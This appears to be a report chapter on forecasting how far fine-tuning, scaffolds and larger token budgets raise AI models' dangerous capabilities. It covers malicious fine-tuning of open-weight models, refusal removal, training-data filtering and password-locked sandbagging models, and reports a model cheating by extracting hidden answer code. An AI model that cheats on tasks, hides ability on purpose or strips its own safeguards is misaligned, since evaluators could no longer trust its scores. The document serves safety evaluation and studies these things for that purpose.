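If the trigger is 40%, the developer takes no action. But suppose 10 of the other 65 failures are tradeoffs. A second tester could read the same 100 runs, follow the same guidelines, and correct those 10 as well. The result would then be 45%, and the developer would have to act.

Correcting a run does not change the model's parameters, so the adjusted score is a prediction of what training or a better scaffold would do. It assumes that every corrected run would have succeeded. METR tested part of this assumption in a 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o. Reviewers identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs and classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. METR then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning did not support. It rewound each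 run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue, stepping in again if the agent repeated the error. Only four of the ten corrected runs succeeded.

At that rate, the 15 spurious failures in the invented example would yield 6 more successes, for an adjusted score of 26% instead of 35%. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Its 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%, which puts the adjusted score between 22% and 31%. Three of the six runs that still failed did so because the agent got stuck repeating an action, which the guidelines class as a spurious failure. If the testers had corrected that too and all three runs had succeeded, the adjusted score would be about 31%.

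A "real" failure is one that nobody yet knows how to fix easily, so a failure can stop being "real" as methods improve. GPT-4o's most common mistake was bad reasoning, which caused 43 of the 152 failures, and the models that appeared in late 2024 were better at reasoning. A tester who had left such failures uncorrected a few months earlier may well have underestimated what training could soon achieve.

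METR suggests several ways to check testers' work. A failure is more likely to be spurious if an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps making the same error in the same direction. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that the testers had grounds for every failure they left uncorrected. A score that falls after the testers exclude or repeat some runs is a warning sign, because these corrections should never lower it. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to do so. That attempt is the most informative check because it compares the testers' prediction with an actual result. METR describes the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and at the time of writing nobody there had carried out a full evaluation with them.

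### Which runs count as successes

More recent METR reports usually give a time horizon instead of a success rate. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The testers read through failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and some that required abilities the agent's set-up did not provide. Excluding these tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. In other runs the model had cheated, and counting those as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes. These changes were small compared with the interval.

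By the middle of 2026 they no longer were. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on what the testers do with such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
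|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other test results and the long-term trend, that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Cheating makes it harder to forecast the effect of fine-tuning, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, and training it not to cheat might reveal that it could.

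The testers trained no parameters in either evaluation. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve results drastically. To allow for six months of further development, METR extrapolated the past growth in time horizons and took a high estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. This estimate covers everything OpenAI was likely to do in that period, including training new models, as long as the trend held. It does not isolate how much fine-tuning would improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself.

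### Better scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI sell programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, with scaffolds tuned for their own models. If general-purpose scaffolds left much ability unused, these products should do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with METR's standard scaffolds and found no clear improvement. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat the standard scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. One likely reason is that people normally supervise these products as they work, but in the test the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

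The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes larger effects. Two weeks of work on a leading model's prompts, tools and agent design raised its success rate on cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic one needed. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold in late 2024. The difference has since narrowed, though this may be only because agents were running out of unsolved tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of agents and found that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

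None of these comparisons involved training any parameters. They may also conflict less than they seem to. Opus 4.5 did as well in a very simple METR scaffold as in Claude Code, but it came out about a year after AISI saw the largest difference on SWE-bench, and AISI also found that difference shrinking. A poor scaffold can still easily lower a model's score. In the GPT-4 experiment, two well-known open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. A wide spread between scaffolds therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could greatly improve on a good one. A forecaster needs to know the likely gain over the scaffold that the developer used in its tests.

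### Larger token budgets

GPT-4 agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens. Recent models can benefit from far more, at least in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that raising the token limit from 10 million to 50 million let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

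AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. That is a gain of a little over 5 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10. An attacker could pay for this without having the data, hardware or skill that training requires.

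The same increase looks larger still in AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, which uses a stricter time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours. AISI has also reported that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, recent models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. Similarly, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and calls for much longer ones. Once an agent solves nearly everything in a test, the test cannot measure what fine-tuning would add.

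More tokens help more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests outside cybersecurity. The agents could submit answers repeatedly, and when a run grew too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced the earlier part.

| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
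|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

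The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software tests partly reflect their high usual token limits. AISI puts the improvement on software tasks at about 25% when measured from 1 million tokens instead. METR similarly saw only modest gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beyond 5 million tokens, and when it gave Opus 4.5 four times its usual 8 million tokens in Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual limit is very low, yet a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

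One plausible explanation, from McFadyen and colleagues, is that extra tokens help when an agent can search, check its work and revise it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget added 15.5 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it did not. If this explanation is correct, extra tokens, like reinforcement learning, would probably help an attacker more with breaking into computers than with laboratory work.

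None of these experiments changed the models' parameters, so the gain from a larger budget belongs in the model's present score, not in the forecast for fine-tuning. The gains from a larger budget and from training may overlap, though. Training can teach a model to solve at the first attempt what once took it a long search, so adding the two gains together would count some of the improvement twice. Training may also make a model better at using a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, although those models differed in much more than their fine-tuning. To find out which effect is larger for a particular model, a tester would have to run it before and after fine-tuning, in the same scaffold, at several token limits up to the most the attacker could afford.

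## Training a model as an attacker would before releasing its weights

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 120 billion parameters. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested only the version they were about to publish. Surveys of past gains and experiments with scaffolds give only indirect evidence of how much an attacker could increase a model's capabilities through training. Malicious fine-tuning is an attempt to measure this directly.

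### The attacker and the training

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the means to collect expert data in a dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss. OpenAI used the training system behind its own reasoning models, so its team was probably better equipped than nearly all the attackers it was simulating. The description of the attacker does not specify a time period, and the test could not cover methods invented after 2025.

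The training had two parts. The first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on general science questions. The second trained it on tasks from the dangerous field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it expert data, including extra training on debugging laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at this. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises where the player has to find hidden text.

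OpenAI's rules also cover a third danger, AI systems that speed up AI research. The researchers left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from that threshold and had already received a lot of training on similar tasks.

They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help.

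OpenAI kept some tests out of the training so that the scores would not reflect memorized answers. It reserved the professional-level hacking challenges for the final test and used a separate public set to decide when to stop training. For biology, it created TroubleshootingBench from 52 laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online.

### Biology

Biology scores rose substantially during training, most of all on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero on these because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned model scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%. A large part of the gain therefore came from removing refusals (*r* in the first section), and that part doesn't show whether the model learned any biology. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and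 to web browsing, which supplies facts the model may not know.

The models still had difficulty debugging laboratory procedures. One test, ProtocolQA, has 108 open-ended questions about errors in published procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model, including the one given extra training, scored below the median expert's 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, every model scored below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge (the kind people usually learn by working in a laboratory) and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests.

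SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested the model. On four of its question sets, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included agent tasks and manual probing, the model was less reliable and showed less depth than o3.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. It had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was already ahead before the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities available in open models without substantially advancing them. DeepSeek R1 was the main comparison at first, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study and were competitive with the fine-tuned model, which added to the evidence for this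 conclusion. These rankings are from August 2025, and much stronger open models have appeared since.

### Cybersecurity

The same training improved the model's hacking very little. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3 and slightly above the original model, though its lead over the original was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated networks, where an agent has to link several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero without help, so these tests could not have shown a small improvement.

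The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful runs by a stronger model, an early version of o3, and separately had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points. Repeating the attempts would have raised the score further, but OpenAI projected that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts per challenge.

OpenAI gives three reasons for the small gain. First, the original model never refused these challenges, so removing refusals didn't help. Second, browsing rarely helped, because the model didn't try it in 74% of runs and found useful information in only 4%. Third, most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix these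 habits.

This agrees with METR's tentative conclusion about GPT-4, that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. But if general weaknesses were limiting gpt-oss's hacking score, better general training might raise it a good deal. OpenAI's experiment did not test that.

### How far the result reaches

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in either field. The argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, and that o3 is below the threshold. The researchers tested the first claim, though their measurements had some noise. The second claim is a judgement OpenAI had already made about o3, and any error in it would carry over to the conclusion about gpt-oss.

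The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their scaffolds were simple, and their training data was small and didn't cover some areas, such as previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try longer training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data, although many dangerous abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Some scores had confidence intervals several points wide, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

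The comparison with other open models has another weakness, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. It used special prompts to get past the rivals' refusals but gave them no extra training and, in most of the tests, no browsing. OpenAI points out that this should favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still matches it is probably more capable. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little, but it also means that nobody had measured how dangerous the rivals could become. OpenAI itself warns that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach the threshold.

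### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted 11. METR made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of those, although the table in METR's account adds up to eight.

METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain, and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. METR first saw a draft of the method with early results from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. After receiving the reviewers' comments, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss. It made some substantial changes. It added the practice data on laboratory procedures at METR's suggestion, and after further checks it replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance.

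METR considered six of its recommendations urgent, and OpenAI carried out five of them. The exception was a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". METR complained that OpenAI had not published what a model would have to score, which experts it would have to beat, or why.

The lack of published criteria matters because the rating may have depended on very few tests. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. The reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI refused because no other test gave the same information. The choice of baseline can also reverse a result. On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that the experts reached when OpenAI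 took their most common answer to each question. An outsider can't tell which of these results counted toward the rating.

OpenAI first replied that its ratings come from a holistic process that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before the tests were run. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Readers can therefore see roughly how far fine-tuning moved gpt-oss, but they can't tell how much further it would have had to move to reach a threshold.

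METR also disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. It says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study from the passage about the missing criteria. OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential, so readers cannot find out whether the draft was more specific.

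METR was not asked to consider a scenario in which a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could start from that model for free. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open model into four levels, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources, and points out that a skilled team can remove the model's refusals once and publish the result for everyone else. An attacker with a small budget can therefore benefit from much more training of an open-weight model than that budget would buy.

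### Measuring the effect of refusals alone

OpenAI had expert data and a large budget, but people with neither can achieve much of what its training did in biology, because removing refusals is cheap. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much difference removing refusals makes. The team published software that removes an open-weight model's safeguards and tests the model before and after.

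They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the two versions. A direct measurement would need a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, which would be risky to publish. The toolkit therefore takes two separate measurements and multiplies them:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × accuracy on harmless proxy questions

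Apart from the scale, this is the formula from the first section, (1 − *r*) × *a*. The proxy questions are multiple-choice, and the toolkit records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. The table shows biology results after training on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. To the nearest percentage point, the training left accuracy unchanged in all six models.

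| Model | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 15% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 3% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 18% | 77% |

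The refusals had hidden the models' knowledge without removing any of it. As released, the largest Llama looks hardly more dangerous than the smallest, but with refusals removed, its product is twice as high. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between released models and the same models without refusals tends to grow with model size, because larger models contain more knowledge.

The score without safeguards is the one to compare with a threshold, because the size of the gap can be misleading. The 1.5B Qwen model has a gap of only 3 points because it complied with most dangerous requests from the start. The 70B Llama is more capable than the 8B one but has a smaller gap for the same reason.

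Users can also remove refusals by accident. After training on 1,000 ordinary, safe examples, the 405B Llama complied with 77% of the dangerous biology requests, nearly as many as after the harmful training. Both kinds of training usually lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, and by less in the larger models. A method that edits the parameters directly, without training, largely avoided this loss.

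The product assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the proxy questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the danger if the dangerous requests are harder. Models can also easily raise their proxy scores with shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the proxy's biology questions, so the smallest Llama's 57% is much weaker evidence of biology knowledge than it appears. The toolkit's harmful examples teach compliance and little else, so the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could do and don't show what training in biology would add.

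### Knowledge missing from the original training data

If refusals only hide dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out of the model. A forecaster would then need to estimate how much fine-tuning it would take to add it.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they filtered out training documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the unfiltered model on tests of the targeted topics and equally well on unrelated tests.

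The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about those same topics. The filtered models still resisted the attack. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. They could also fail by accident. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid one of them, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

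This experiment is the best evidence that fine-tuning has trouble adding knowledge a model never had, but the attack was small next to the one OpenAI imagined. It took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip. A million dollars would buy more than 7,000 times as much computing time. The attackers also restored much less text than the filter had removed. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 40 billion tokens, most of them probably harmless biology. The experiment shows that restoring the knowledge takes more than a hobbyist could do in a weekend, but not whether a well-funded group could do it.

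OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering. It filtered hazardous material out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was about equally good at general tasks but had not had the same reduction. One likely explanation is that most facts still appear somewhere after the text is halved, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the topic. OpenAI suggests that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but it also lists the missing documents among the things that could have raised the model's scores.

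Filtering failed more clearly in a study by Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, and its research partners. They tested models trained on biological data, including Evo 2, whose developers had excluded data on dangerous pathogens. Harmful knowledge could persist in the models' inner layers, and common techniques such as fine-tuning could recover it. A biological model may be able to infer much of the missing information from data on related organisms. It would be harder for a language model to infer a particular laboratory method that its training data never described. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a filter that works for one kind of model will work for another.

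Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Filtering therefore helps least with systems like OpenAI's biology model, which could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model. This is true of single facts but less convincing for a long task in which the model has to combine many of them.

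Researchers have mostly tried to protect open models with defences added after the main training, and these remain fragile. Tse and colleagues cite work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke some of the best methods for making a model forget. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as an attacker keeps training. It counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, so a defence can also work by destroying that ability when someone tampers with the model. A tester who measures only compliance would miss this protection.

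### Open-weight releases in 2026

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public reports on the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found no sign that the developers had tested the models with their safeguards removed. By late 2026, there was more agreement that developers should do so. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, a leading developer of open models that makes the GLM models.

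The clearest example of a 2026 release with such a test is Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, which adversarially fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Outside groups also tested the models, with FAR.AI covering weapons and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines Lab reports that they found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed. Like OpenAI's conclusion about biology, this is a comparison with the open models available at the time, which had improved a great deal since OpenAI's comparison.

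Public evidence on the year's most capable Chinese releases comes mainly from outsiders who tested the models after release, and it is unclear whether the developers ran their own fine-tuning tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology and hacking tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Forkast describes an assessment in which that model helped with offensive hacking without objecting. An attacker has little need to remove refusals from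 models like these, so a malicious fine-tuning test would mainly need to measure what further training adds.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Selected security partners tested it first, and Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. The company said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training stay with the model when someone downloads it.

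Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, tested GLM-5.3 after its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic also altered a copy of the model to weaken its refusals, and that the altered copy still performed most of its normal tasks. Weakening refusals is the easier half of malicious fine-tuning, and this result does not show how much better at hacking a determined group could make GLM-5.3.

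The history of GLM-5.3 does show how much further training added to its predecessor. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* explains that the two models share the same base model, and that Z.ai got the improvement by scaling up the training that follows. Its own figures are:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
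| ExploitBench (exploiting real flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed on a two-hour budget | 29 | 105 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

The score on ExploitBench more than doubled within about two months of GLM-5.2's release. Anthropic's tests support the claim of a real improvement. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 of Anthropic's 100 exploitation tasks, and GLM-5.2 at none.

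This is very different from OpenAI's flat result with gpt-oss. Z.ai may have spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could, and it started with a stronger model. The choice of training tasks probably mattered too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model practised hacking in controlled environments. Z.ai also trained it on many other kinds of task, and its score for ordinary command-line work rose sixfold. OpenAI had found that general weaknesses as an agent held gpt-oss back. If training that corrects such weaknesses also raises hacking scores, a test that trains a model only on hacking exercises will underestimate an attacker who can do both kinds of training.

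## Testing whether fine-tuning recovers an ability known to be hidden

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, the model's score barely changed. The model may already have been close to the best it could do, or the training may have missed ability that a better method would have brought out. The score alone doesn't show which is true, because nobody knows the most an ordinary model can do. To learn how much fine-tuning misses, researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model and then test whether fine-tuning recovers it.

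The resulting model is password-locked, meaning it performs well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. The testers try to raise its score without the password, then compare the result with the score it gets with the password.

### The share of the gap recovered

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express success as a fraction of the hidden performance:

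share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password, and 65% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has recovered (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 75% of the gap. But if new safeguards were required at 70%, the tester would have cleared a model that can score 80%.

The share of the gap that fine-tuning recovers is unreliable when the gap is small. An error of 3 points in the final score changes the share by 5 percentage points if the gap is 60 points, and by 23 if the gap is 13. The share can also exceed 100%, because fine-tuning may raise a model's score above what it gets with the password.

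### Training on correct answers

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on good answers to prompts that contained the password and on a weaker model's answers to prompts that did not. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the exact phrase. The tasks were writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects.

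On tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which has one-letter answers, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

The demonstrations had to be correct, and the model had to be able to imitate them. When the answers came from Llama 7B, an older model that was often wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, however many answers the researchers added. For explaining bugs, training on reference explanations left the locked model well short of its score with the password. It recovered nearly all of the difference when trained on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate.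 Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Taylor, Black and colleagues reported a similar result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) for two locked versions of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained for many passes on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test, then kept the trained version with the highest test score. This fully recovered the hidden performance on the tasks they trained on. Choosing the version by its test score probably makes the method look slightly more effective than it is.

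Only part of the gain was recovered hidden ability. On a set of hacking exercises, training raised one locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The share recovered is about 270%, so roughly 22 of the 35 points came from something other than undoing the lock. The same training raised the science test score of a model with no lock by 10 points.

Accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show whether training revealed an ability or taught it. A developer needs to know which happened to tell whether its model withheld ability in a test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training data. Trainers record the model's prediction error on each example before training on it, add up these errors, and subtract the total error that the finished model would make on the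 same examples. The difference should be small if the model already had the ability.

### Training on graded attempts

For some dangerous tasks, testers may have no good demonstrations but still be able to recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model produced 640 answers and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance at writing code and explaining bugs.

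It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that solves very few math problems. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts produces about 32 correct answers in a round of 640 attempts, enough to fill half of the next training set. If it succeeds in only 0.1%, more than half of the rounds produce no correct answers to reward.

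Reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps when the researchers first trained the locked model briefly on a few mediocre answers from Pythia's 7-billion-parameter version. This preliminary training worked best when they stopped it earlier than the model's test scores suggested.

These conditions may have made the hidden ability easier to recover than it would be in practice. The weak answers came from a small model that had learned to imitate the strong one, so they contained at least some useful attempts. A model that underperforms for another reason may never make an attempt worth rewarding.

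### Fine-tuning compared with other methods

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both reveal hidden ability in that study, but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

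Le and colleagues thought that steering had failed because earlier researchers had used the wrong operation. They developed a method they call grafting. They run a model in its locked and unlocked states, find the internal direction along which the two differ most consistently, and then set the locked model's position along that direction to its unlocked value. Steering usually just pushes the activity some distance along the direction, which may not be far enough. They compared several methods on eleven locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, using school science questions:

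| Method | Average share recovered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Grafting | 94% to 101% |
| Setting the position to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 0% to 3% |

Grafting changes no parameters and can work with as few as two pairs of locked and unlocked runs, but a tester must first obtain the unlocked runs. These can be on a harmless subject, since a graft fitted on school science recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge. Grafting without any use of the password recovered about 28%. Fine-tuning needs correct answers but no password, so it is more practical for a tester who doesn't know whether the model is hiding anything.

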